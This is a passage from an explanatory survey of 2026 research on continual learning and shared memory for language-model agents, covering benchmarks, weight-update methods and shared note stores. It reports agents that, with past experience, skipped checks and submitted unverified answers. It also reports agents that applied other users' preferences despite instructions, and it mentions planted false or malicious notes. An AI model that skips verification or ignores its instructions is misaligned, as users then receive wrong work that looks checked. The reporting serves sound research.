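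In the sleep paper, Behrouz and colleagues compared self-distillation with a standard form of reinforcement learning on competition maths problems. With a model of 1.7 billion weights, self-distillation scored 0.6, 1.4 and 2.0 points higher on three sets of problems. With 8 billion weights, it scored 0.2 points higher on two sets and 0.7 points lower on the other. These differences are tiny, and one of the sets, the 2024 AIME competition, has only 30 problems. We can also infer little about the solicitor's case from these results, because a maths answer usually comes back marked right or wrong, with no comment to learn from.

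Self-distillation can only teach a model what it can already do when given the comment. If the comment is wrong, or the model misunderstands it, the training will put the mistake into the weights. Self-distillation also doesn't settle how widely a lesson such as the 21-day rule applies.

A service could apply such updates to a model in use by collecting comments during the day and training an adapter for each customer at night, on the kind of schedule that Dennis and colleagues tested. Separate adapters would keep one firm's rules out of another's letters, but the service would give up the benefit of pooling everyone's reactions, which Cursor gets by training a single set of weights on them.

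### How large and how long the tests are

The table compares the experiments by the size of the model, the length of the stream of lessons and the amount of forgetting.

| Method | Largest model tested | Stream of lessons | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 7 billion weights | Passages, one after another | Earlier passages gradually lost |
| Nightly consolidation | 7 billion | Four conversations, with full retraining each time | 80% of the first conversation kept; effect on general ability not measured |
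| Sleep | 8 billion | Two languages in turn | Little, with three stages of consolidation |
| LoRA adapter | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts | Score on general questions down 71% |
| Sparse memory | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts | Score on general questions down 11% |
| Changes too small to alter the rounded weights | 27 billion, or 8 billion for a stream | Six batches of facts, with rehearsal | At least 92.8% of each earlier batch kept; one general test down 13.7 points |
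| Test-time training | 3 billion | One text of 128,000 tokens | Complete, when the text ends |
| Self-distillation | 8 billion | None | Not measured |

None of these experiments used a frontier-size model. If the largest models have about a trillion weights, they are about 37 times the size of the biggest model in the table and 125 times the size of the 8-billion-weight models. Developers do fine-tune much larger models with LoRA, but usually in a single round of training before deployment. Cursor's retraining of Composer is the closest thing to continual learning in a widely used commercial model.

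Results from small models could understate or overstate how well these methods work in larger ones. Larger models usually forget less, as Harmon and colleagues found, so sparse updates might do even better in them. But SEAL has to fine-tune and question the model to test each piece of text it writes, and this takes more compute as the model grows.

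## How much do today's agents improve with experience?

Most experiments with weight updates check whether a model remembers facts that researchers taught it. An employer would care more about whether doing earlier jobs makes an agent better at later ones. Most commercial agents have fixed weights, so they can improve this way only by using a record of past work. In 2026, several groups tested how well this works, and some also let the model's weights change during the tests.

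### Telling learning from ability

To measure how much an agent learns from experience, researchers run it through the same jobs twice. In one run it keeps whatever it gathers from job to job, and in the other it starts every job from scratch. Because the jobs are the same, the difference between the scores measures how much the experience helped. Scores from the first run alone can't show this. The agent might have scored as high on the fortieth job with no experience, and its scores might rise only because the later jobs are easier.

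Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call this difference the gain. Their tasks use different scoring scales, so they divide the gain by the room the agent had for improvement:

normalised gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

An agent whose score rises from 0.2 to 0.4 has made a quarter of its possible 0.8 improvement. One that rises from 0.8 to 0.9 has made half of its possible 0.2 improvement, so its normalised gain is higher even though its score rose half as much.

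### A database that changes halfway

In one of the tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. The columns have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0.

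The eighth question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that has kept a record can look up which table holds the electronics reviews and which column marks a verified purchase, so it needs one query and scores 1 − 1/15 = 0.93. An agent without a record might need three queries and score 0.80. The gain is 0.13, and the normalised gain is 0.13/0.20, or about 67%.

After question 20 the database changes, and the agent has to notice this for itself. For example, the electronics table gets a new column with updated prices but keeps the old one. An agent that relies on its record queries the old column, gets a believable but wrong price, and scores 0. An agent with no record might use four queries to explore the table, find both columns and score 0.73. The gain from experience on that question is therefore −0.73.

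Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best on this task, running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It scored 22.053 out of 40 with experience and 8.200 without:

(22.053 − 8.200) / (40 − 8.200) = 43.6%

### Results in six domains

Asawa and colleagues tested five models released between December 2025 and April 2026, combined with several ways of keeping experience. The simplest leaves the whole record of earlier work in the context. With a notepad, the model rewrites its own notes at each step. Mem0 is software that extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook of lessons after each job. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keep one long conversation and compact it as it grows.

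The best of the twelve combinations was Sonnet 4.6 with the whole record in its context, at 25.4%. The table breaks this result down by task, using the researchers' totals.

| Task | What an agent can learn | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales, 12 rounds | How fast sales of each kind of product grow | 71% |
| Querying a database, 40 questions | Table names, units and other quirks | 25% |
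| Monitoring radio channels, 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Fixing bugs in two software projects, 19 bugs | Where the code and its tests are | 23% |
| Estimating survival from a fictional disease, 20 studies | Which patient traits matter across studies | 7% |
| Playing poker against fixed strategies, 120 hands | How each opponent bets | 3% |

The sales task supplies nearly half of the average, and the mean of the other five is about 16%.

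These percentages also understate what the agents achieved, because some of the maximum scores are out of reach. To get a perfect score on the database task, an agent would have to answer every question, including the first, without looking at the database. A human benchmark would be more informative. Snorkel AI, which helped build the test, mentions on its leaderboard page, *Continual Learning Bench*, that one is in progress for some of the tasks. Until it is published, nobody can tell whether 25% is poor or close to what a competent person would manage.

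The next table shows the average normalised gain from each method of keeping experience, for the three models that the researchers tested with more than one method.

| Way of keeping experience | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record in context | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Mem0 | – | 20.2% | – |
| ACE | – | 8.6% | – |
| Coding agent | 23.9% (Claude Code) | 14.6% (Codex) | – |

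Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. Plain context usually scored higher in their tests, and GPT-5.4 with its whole record in context cost about $18 per run, compared with $63 for ACE. But the margins of error are 3 to 9 points, so several of the comparisons are ties, and with Gemini the notepad scored higher.

On 25 November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems, with no models newer than those in the June paper, though other leaderboards on its site included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The leaderboard's figures also differ slightly from the paper's. Claude Code and plain context tie for the highest gain with Sonnet 4.6, at 24.1%, and Mem0 beats plain context with GPT-5.4, by 22.4% to 18.9%. Plain context's lead therefore looks less secure than it does in the paper, and the results may not hold for the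 newest models.

### Clinging and overreacting

Asawa and colleagues often saw agents stick to mistaken early beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. A wrong guess in the record looks much like a fact, and an agent that relies on its record to save effort has little reason to check it.

Agents also made the opposite mistake of reacting too much to the latest round. In the sales task, one agent scored 0.945 in a round and decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York. It then forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. When this scored 0.936, it decided it had underestimated demand, and forecast a rise from 321 to 580 over five years. The true growth rates in this task never change, so the agent should have averaged over all its rounds.

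In the survival task, an agent ignored useful evidence. The fifteenth of its 20 studies did not measure certain patient traits, but the agent had already seen data on them. It decided that the 28 patient groups defined by those traits belonged to some other study, and submitted the same three survival figures for each group. It scored 0.005, while the average maximum was 0.162.

In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (the standard betting unit) over 120 hands when it kept notes, but 317 when it treated each hand as its first. The opponent changes strategy four times during the task, so a lesson such as "this player never folds" becomes harmful once the opponent starts folding often. That may explain why the notes hurt, although keeping its whole record left the same model no worse off than having no experience.

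### Context against weight updates

Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 17 November 2026), a study from Apple and the University of California, San Diego, compared adapting the context with adapting the weights under the same conditions. It used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights.

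The model worked through 109 tasks in four settings: 22 bugs in the Python library xarray, 21 tasks with files in a set of simulated apps, 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory, and 44 faulty queries on a financial database. The researchers used five task orders in each setting. The model made 16 attempts at each new task, and its score was the share that succeeded. It learned from those attempts only after they were scored, then made at least one more round of 16 and learned from those too. Each score therefore measures how much earlier tasks helped with a new one.

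The model could keep past attempts in its context, up to about 76,000 tokens. It could also update a LoRA adapter, either by reinforcement learning on the attempts' scores or by self-distillation, using a successful attempt or the task's feedback in place of a user's comment. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The rows with retained context use the version that did best on its own, which kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding attempts when it reached the token limit.

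| Method | Code bugs | File tasks | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation only | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Retained context only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and self-distillation | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
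| Context and reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Retained context raised the mean by 20.6 points, and adding reinforcement learning raised it by another 2.2. The standard errors were 1.0 and 1.3 points, so the second gain could be due to chance. The researchers also chose the best of the fifteen set-ups after seeing the results, which biases the 51.6% slightly upward.

Reinforcement learning helped most when the context held worse material. In one version, the record included failed attempts as well as successful ones, and the model reached 43.5% using context alone. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 49.8% and improved the result in all 20 combinations of setting and task order. But the model reached 49.4% with no weight updates when the context held a better selection of past attempts, so for this model, choosing what to keep in the context mattered about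 as much as training.

In both forms of learning, the model also got far more practice than a deployed agent does. It made 32 graded attempts at every task, or 48 with self-distillation. An agent working for a solicitor drafts a letter once or twice, without being graded.

### Why experience led agents to skip checks

With past attempts in its context, the model needed fewer steps. It read less of the xarray code, almost stopped looking up how the apps worked, and surveyed the simulated laboratory less often. This is a real benefit of experience, because the code, the apps and the laboratory stay the same from task to task.

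But the model also stopped checking things that did change. On the database, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. In one of the app tasks, it had to read a $119 electricity bill and ask each of three roommates for an equal share, which is $29.75 when split four ways. In one attempt, it asked each for $31.25 and finished without checking the amount. That is the right share of a $125 bill, so the number may have come from a similar task in its record.

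Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking while keeping most of the time saved. On the electricity bill task, the share of attempts that checked the final state of the apps rose from 6% to 44%, and successful attempts rose from 10 of 16 to all 16. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that the record encourages shortcuts, and that reinforcement learning, which trains on scores, corrects the ones that fail on the current task. Self-distillation restored checking less consistently. They think this may be because the model learns from a version of itself that also relies on its context, and so may copy the same shortcuts.

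The researchers do not claim that the extra checks caused the extra successes. In one database task, the agent trained by reinforcement learning queried the data every time and passed 2 of 16 attempts, while the one trained by self-distillation never queried it and passed 6. A check helps only if the model runs the right one and understands the result.

### Small models and frontier systems

The gains of a model with 9 billion weights are a poor guide to how much a frontier system would gain. Without experience, the smaller model fixed only 13.4% of the xarray bugs, and many of its attempts ran out of steps. Adding past attempts to its context sharply reduced the number of unfinished attempts, but a frontier model has probably already learned in training how to finish such tasks. Asawa and colleagues note that pass-or-fail scores on this kind of coding task are already saturated, which leaves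 little room for experience to raise them.

There is no obvious relationship between a model's ability and how much it gains from experience. In Continual Learning Bench, with the whole record in context, Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 (19.5% against 25.4%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash (6.2% against 16.4%).

The small model is more useful as evidence of how agents go wrong. When it skips checks, it makes a similar mistake to frontier agents that trust an outdated record: it assumes that what was true of an earlier job is true of this one. Neither study tested whether reinforcement learning would fix this in a frontier model.

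### What kind of change the agent faces

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights. Some methods rewrote the model's instructions, others changed its weights through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and others compressed the context. The researchers varied how the world changed between stages of learning, and no method did well under every kind of change.

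The model learned three unrelated subjects in turn: tool use, finance questions and biology. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, improved the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when the model moved on to biology. Self-distillation was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above where they started.

In another test, the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 without forgetting those that hadn't. Self-distillation roughly halved its score on unchanged facts, from 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, apparently because training kept pulling the model towards a mixture of its old and new beliefs. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning did best overall, although its average improvement was only 1.6 points.

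The results reversed when the feedback was noisy. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall in the next 30 days. Reinforcement learning made the predictions worse, probably because a share can fall after an excellent report, so the score often rewarded the wrong reasoning. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years, against roughly 50% before training. That figure may overstate the model's skill, because a model that always predicts a rise will score well in a year when most shares go up.

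The last test used chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook of lessons raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-weight model's success rate on the same chains from zero to 40%, but the model reached only 6.7% on ten-step chains.

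### Using a lesson as well as remembering it

Many memory tests check whether a model can recall a fact in much the same form as it received it. The conference paper *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests six abilities on news, changes to open-source software and the changing histories of individual users. The table applies each ability to the solicitor's assistant and its 21-day rule.

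| Ability | What the assistant would have to do |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | State the firm's deadline when someone asks |
| Temporal update | Switch to 28 days when the firm changes the rule, and stop using 21 |
| Referential resolution | Understand "our usual deadline" |
| Composition | Work out that a letter dated 1 March needs a reply by 22 March |
| Implicit relevance | Apply the rule when the request is only to draft a letter |
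| Boundary awareness | Recognise that nobody has told it the rule for letters with a court date |

The researchers found common, systematic failures both in systems that look up stored text and in systems that update their weights. So putting a lesson into the weights doesn't by itself ensure that a system knows when the lesson applies.

### Where the tests agree and conflict

Agents usually do better with some record of their experience than with none. All twelve systems in Continual Learning Bench had a positive average gain, and so did every way of keeping context that Mirtaheri and colleagues tried. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 346 rounds of tasks, and every memory set-up beat the same agent without memory. The gains are still well short of the maximum. Mirtaheri and colleagues' best average works out at 32% of the possible improvement, and the best system in Continual Learning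 Bench reached 25.4%, although the tasks and models differ.

The evidence conflicts on whether special memory software is worth adding. It seldom beat the plain record in Continual Learning Bench. In SCLATE, it did worse than the agent's built-in memory in only 11 of 50 comparisons, and eight of those involved an agent whose notes were strong. The benefit seems to depend on how good the built-in memory is.

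Researchers also disagree about whether lessons from one kind of work help with another. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), memories from other kinds of programming raised coding agents' average scores by 3.7% on six benchmarks. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, found that a single memory for every kind of code repair did no better than a memory that never changed, while separate memories for each kind did better than both. In an experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, memories from the other three settings helped the model fix code bugs but made it worse at the file tasks.

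Some of these conflicts probably come from how researchers choose the sequence of tasks, since a good memory can look useless when the tasks have little in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) compared ordinary sequences with ones designed so that earlier solutions or evidence would be useful later. The differences between good and bad memory designs hardly showed on the ordinary sequences but were clearer on the controlled ones. On ordinary sequences or new tasks, the gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse.

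Harrington and colleagues conclude that text-based methods fall short in most situations, while in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study retained context gave most of the gain. The two studies seem to disagree about whether text is enough, but they studied it under different conditions. Harrington and colleagues' text methods condensed experience into general instructions and were then tested on new subjects or changed facts. Mirtaheri and colleagues kept full records of successful attempts and stayed in one environment, which suits context much better.

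However, an agent's record is no shorter when it stays in one environment. When Mirtaheri and colleagues kept both failed and successful attempts at the xarray bugs, the 76,000 tokens held the attempts from only three to six of the 21 earlier tasks. A million-token window would hold about 13 times as much, or roughly 42 to 84 such tasks. A programmer's agent could get through that many in weeks, and would then have to choose what to drop.

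## Can instances pool experience through shared text?

Most of the agents in these tests learned only from their own past work. But software can also put one instance's notes into another instance's context. If the solicitor's firm keeps a shared store of notes, her colleague's assistant can find "Firm gives clients 21 days to reply" and write 21 days too, even though its weights haven't changed and nobody has corrected it.

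Released models can therefore pool what they learn in use, even with fixed weights. They do it by passing on sentences, as Hinton said people do, so they don't get the advantage he described in copying weight changes.

### How a lesson reaches another instance

An instance usually writes a lesson at the end of a job. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes Spark, a commercial system in which each note has a title, the lesson and a question a later agent might ask, such as "How long do clients get to reply?" The software uses the question to match the note to later jobs.

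The blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning* explains that writing a good note is hard because the instance has to separate what it learned on this job from what every copy already knows, and guess how a fresh instance will interpret a few words. For example, a note that said only "21 days" would be useless, and "always allow 21 days" would be wrong for a court deadline.

The system then filters and files the note. Spark rejects malicious or low-value notes and adds repeated ones to the existing note as further evidence. Kurrent's *Shared memory* lets a team file a note under one code repository, a project or the whole organisation, and choose separately who can see it. The developer tool in Agno's *Institutional learning* makes a lesson saved by one agent available to every agent and team on the same store.

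Later instances retrieve the note and use it. Spark's agents search the store when they think it might help. GitHub (2026) gives its Copilot agents the most recent notes about a code repository at the start of each session. In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing code notices that a version number appears in three files and must match in all three. It saves this as a note that cites all three locations. Another agent later changes the number in one file, checks the cited lines, confirms that the note is still true, and updates the other two files.

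In GitHub's test on its customers, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had these notes and 83% when it didn't. For the reviewing agent, positive feedback rose only from 75% to 77%.

Anthropic also sells shared memory, as text files that several agents can read. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes how a company can give all its agents a read-only store, plus a store for each user that agents can read and write. Anthropic limits each file to about 25,000 tokens and recommends many small files. The online retailer Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-attempt errors with the feature, but Anthropic doesn't explain how Rakuten measured this, so GitHub's comparison is better evidence.

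### A verdict or the answer

Tablan and colleagues tested Spark on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. The agent talks to a customer played by another model and has to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. It succeeds only if the bank's database ends up exactly right. The agent went through all 97 tasks four times, each time with a new conversation.

One version of the agent kept no notes. Another wrote notes after learning only whether it had succeeded. A third wrote notes too, but also received the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed. The researchers then froze the notes that two models, Mistral Large and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, had written in the third version, and let each model read the other's.

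| Model | Notes it could read | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from correct answers | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5's | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Its own, from correct answers | 39.7% | 62 |
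| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large's | 31.4% | 46 |

Notes containing only a verdict helped Mistral a little, and notes containing the answer helped much more. Mistral never solved 84 of the tasks without notes. It solved five of these with verdicts and 22 with answers. An agent can learn from a verdict that its approach failed, but it still has to find a better one.

However, Mistral kept what it learned from verdicts more reliably than what it learned from answers. When it had solved a task in one round, it solved it again in the next 88% of the time with verdicts and 65% with answers. This is probably because the tasks it solved without being given the answer were mostly ones it could already nearly do.

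Models also benefited from each other's notes. Mistral did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own, and Sonnet gained from the notes of a much weaker model. On tasks that the model reading the notes had never solved alone but the model that wrote them had, about 31% of attempts succeeded in each direction, although Sonnet's figure comes from only seven tasks.

Sharing a store across models doesn't always work so well. Tablan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one model's notes made another do worse than it did with no notes. In *EpiCon* (2026), a bank of past experience raised average scores by only 1.7 to 4.9 points in four combinations of models and agent software.

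The banking experiment shows only that instances can help each other with problems that recur. During the first round, the store filled with lessons from other tasks, but the agents with notes did about as well as those without. The gains came in later rounds, when an agent met the same task again. The researchers reasonably argue that the notes are more than stored answers, because each one is a general rule about a situation and the customer behaves differently each time. However, they ran each condition only once, gave the agents perfectly reliable feedback, and work for the company that makes Spark.

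### Larger groups

Lessons can carry over to new tasks when the tasks have steps in common. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) built stores from the successful attempts of about 35 models, and 34 models then used them on tasks that were not in the stores. On household chores simulated in text, the success rate rose from 47% to 55%. It reached 64% when a small program, trained to predict which records would help, chose what the agents read. On website tasks, the success rate rose only from 18% to 20%, or about two more tasks out of 88.

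Even records of a different type of chore helped, raising success on the household tasks to 60%. Records from weaker models also helped stronger ones. Success on the chores rose steadily as the store grew, but success on the websites dipped when the store was half its final size. The researchers suspect that a medium-sized store often supplies records that look relevant but aren't.

Instances gain most from shared experience when they have little of their own. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, gave 20 simulated users an agent each and varied which websites each user had experience with. Where users had no experience of a site, sharing increased the proportion of correct steps by 4.1 points. The gain was 1.3 points where their own notes covered the site about half the time, and zero where they nearly always did. Pooling through text therefore mostly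 saves an instance from rediscovering what another has already learned, which helps a new assistant much more than one that has done the job for a year.

Adding more copies to a single problem also has limits. In *AgentFugue* (2026), copies of one agent shared a memory while working on the same question, and the quality of each copy's work stopped improving at about five copies. More copies still raised the chance of a good final answer because they kept exploring in different directions. Much of the benefit disappears when agents lose that variety. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents who debated a question corrected more mistakes than they introduced, but then converged on one answer, so a large group contributed few independent opinions.

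One group reached the size Hinton imagined. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), OpenAI ran roughly ten thousand agents at once in the group that produced its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Agents could message others in their group, while OpenAI's researchers chose each group's problem and passed insights between groups. OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much the sharing contributed.

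### Ten thousand lessons a day

Suppose 10,000 instances each write one lesson of 200 tokens a day. Together they write

10,000 × 200 = 2,000,000 tokens

A context window of 1 million tokens would hold half of one day's lessons and leave no room for work. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so reading all of a day's lessons would cost each instance at least $20, or $200,000 for all 10,000 instances. Doubling the number of instances would double both the lessons and the readers, so the total cost would quadruple.

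*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a similar calculation for one instance working alone. The instance keeps half of a 1-million-token window for notes and writes 10,000 tokens of them a day, so the space lasts 50 days. The 10,000 instances would fill that space in six hours.

So each instance can read only a selection. Twenty lessons take up 4,000 tokens and cost four cents, but they are 0.2% of what the group wrote that day. A lesson is shared only if the software picks it for the instance that needs it. If the solicitor's colleague asks only for "a letter to Mrs Patel", a search based on those words may not find a note about deadlines.

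*Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis, 2026) describes a way for a store of lessons to grow without the model having to read all of it. The agent reads an index with a short label for each lesson and picks a few, and the software adds lessons linked to those, up to a fixed limit. On two sets of financial questions, building the memory took 81% to 85% fewer tokens than with ACE, the method that keeps a playbook of lessons, and accuracy ranged from 4 points lower to about 1.5 points higher. The tests used a single stream of tasks, without sharing between agents. The index also still grows with each new lesson. If each label took 10 tokens, 10,000 new lessons a day would fill a 1-million-token window in ten days. A larger group of agents would have to use software to search the index or merge lessons much more aggressively.

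Merging can make a store of lessons much smaller. In a coding test by Hu and colleagues, software that only added lessons ended up with 462 to 493 of them, while software that could also revise, replace and delete them ended up with 1 to 40. Agents scored higher with the smaller stores in all three runs.

Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCo*, share a lesson only when there is enough evidence for it. Each past job counts at most once, for or against the lesson. If k of n jobs support it, its score is

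(k + z²/2 − z√(k(1 − k/n) + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.645

The score is a cautious estimate of how often a lesson holds, and it is lower when it is based on few jobs. The system shares lessons that score at least 0.35.

| Jobs that support the lesson | Plain success rate | Cautious score | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.27 | No |
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 0.43 | Yes |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 0.25 | No |
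| 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.35 | Yes |

Compared with using the plain rate, the rule cut the number of shared lessons from 736 to 426 and raised success on household tasks by 2.3 points in familiar rooms and 1.4 in new ones. In new rooms, agents with only their own notes succeeded 89.6% of the time, compared with 97.1% for those with only the shared notes and 97.9% for those with both. Only four agents contributed to the store, far fewer than 10,000. When the software always added the same number of notes to the context, instead of choosing those that fitted the current step, success fell by 10.7 points in familiar rooms and 16.1 in new ones.

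A rule like this delays or blocks lessons that come up only once. If an assistant learns that a particular court rejects documents filed after 4 p.m., its note scores 0.27 and isn't shared until a second assistant has the same experience. Cursor's retraining has a similar weakness, since one person's reaction hardly affects the weights.

### Skill that resists writing

A note can record advice that comes from the solicitor's feel for her clients, such as "phone Mrs Patel before sending bad news", and every other instance can follow it. But the note leaves out the judgement behind the advice, which an instance would need for the next client.

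Full records of past work may pass on more of such a skill than advice does, because a model that reads good examples can sometimes copy a way of working that nobody has described. Kim and colleagues stored records of this kind, listing the steps an agent had taken. But full records are far longer than a 200-token lesson, so an instance can read fewer of them.

The gap between sharing text and training shared weights is clearest for physical skills. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a project that retrained one control program, shared by 96 robots, on their attempts at tasks such as assembling a stool. The only feedback was whether each attempt succeeded. Performance generally improved as more robots contributed. Training put skills such as holding a stool leg into the weights, so the robots didn't have to describe them in words.

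*Prosaic Continual Learning* accepts this limit. It argues that notes can give a model nearly all the information it needs for a job, but that improvements in general ability have to wait for the next model. That seems roughly right for the solicitor's assistant, which needs many facts about one firm. It is more doubtful for work in which people mainly gain judgement from experience.

The table compares shared text with the other ways of pooling experience.

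| Route | Delay | Capacity | What is lost | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging gradients in training | Copies synchronise at every step, but users wait months for the release | Whatever the weights can hold | Rare details, and the source of each lesson | Yes, the standard method for large models |
| Retraining on logs | About five hours at Cursor, months elsewhere | Large for habits common to many users, tiny for one-off lessons | The explanation behind a reaction | Yes |
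| Separate weight updates, combined later | At least as long as the training and merging take | An adapter or a full set of weights for each instance | Accuracy, when updates pull in different directions | In some training runs, but no major assistant is known to learn from its users this way |
| Shared text | Seconds or minutes | Almost unlimited storage, but each instance reads only a small part | Skill nobody can put into words, and notes that the search misses | Yes, in GitHub Copilot and Claude Managed Agents |

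Shared text is the only one of the four that can pass on a lesson from a single example within minutes. Unlike an adapter, it also remains usable when the model changes.

### Wrong lessons

An assistant that misreads a correction may spoil one letter, but if it saves the mistake to a shared store, it can spoil letters throughout the firm. Hu and colleagues tested what happens when notes come from agents' own error-prone attempts instead of human demonstrations. Success fell by 5.9 points with shared notes and 1.5 points with private ones. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger of sharing, because the private notes came from other websites and had less effect, whether right or wrong.

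A lesson can also be right for one user and wrong for another. Hu and colleagues showed agents preferences labelled as belonging to other users and told the agents not to apply them, but some did anyway. Their system avoids this by sharing only procedures, such as "check how long this client's firm allows". Each user's agent then looks up the number in that user's private notes.

Checking a note before using it works well when there is something to check it against. GitHub planted false notes in some repositories, with citations to irrelevant or missing code, and its agents found and corrected them in every test. An assistant could check a deadline against the firm's handbook, but it would have no such source for a note about Mrs Patel's temper. Deliberate attacks are another risk. Kim and colleagues' system has no defence against a contributor who saves harmful records, while GitHub accepts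 notes only from work by people with permission to change the repository.

The main advantage of text over weights is that people can read and delete it. Anthropic logs which agent and session wrote each memory, and lets a company restore an earlier version or remove information from the history.

Deletion becomes less reliable when software rewrites the notes. Spark merges similar notes and writes summaries of groups of notes, so a client's details could remain in a summary after someone deletes the original. A firm that may have to erase a client's information would need to trace every note that drew on it.

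## Is the lack of continual learning a bottleneck for AI?

Today's assistants can use one another's lessons through shared notes, but notes carry facts better than skill, and the weights of the main assistants stay fixed between releases. Since 2025, researchers and commentators have argued about how much this holds AI back, often meaning different things by "bottleneck". One claim is that models can't become much more capable without continual learning. Another is that businesses can't get much value from models that lack it. The narrowest is that a model without it can't replace a particular person, such as a solicitor who has spent ten years with the same clients. Someone could accept this last claim and reject the other two.

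### What people learn at work

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, makes the best-known case that the lack of continual learning is a bottleneck. Patel elsewhere describes AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that could completely automate about 95% of knowledge jobs. He had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast that tidied transcripts, picked clips to post and helped him write essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, so they should suit a language model. He rated the results five out of ten, and he still pays a person to do the transcripts.

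A new editor might also start at five out of ten, but Patel's editors got better because they noticed small things and thought about what the audience liked. He thinks this ability to improve is the main reason people are useful, more than their raw intelligence. With a model, all he could do was keep rewriting the instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake, writing down what went wrong, and giving the notes to a new student who has never played.

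He accepted that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad. He rewrites a paragraph, shows the model what he did, and its next suggestions are good. The model loses what it learned when the session ends. Compacting the session into a summary didn't solve the problem either. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it.

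Patel therefore disagreed with Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who had said on the podcast that companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on each task, even if AI progress stopped. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the essay but thought Patel's podcast tools were a weak example. He wrote that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably fix them, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. He thought the obstacle in most useful tasks was instead that agents were confused or bad at acting as agents, and he gave this as the reason that agents in mid-2025 could not match a software engineer who had three hours to work.

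Greenblatt also questioned whether people learn in a fundamentally different way from models. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models learn less well this way because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt. He saw both as differences of degree, and both were shrinking.

### Practising with Excel

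AI companies buy practice environments in which models learn, by reinforcement learning, to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also argued that this spending makes little sense if models will soon learn on the job, because they could then pick up Excel as a new employee does. If models won't soon be able to do that, he argued, AGI isn't close.

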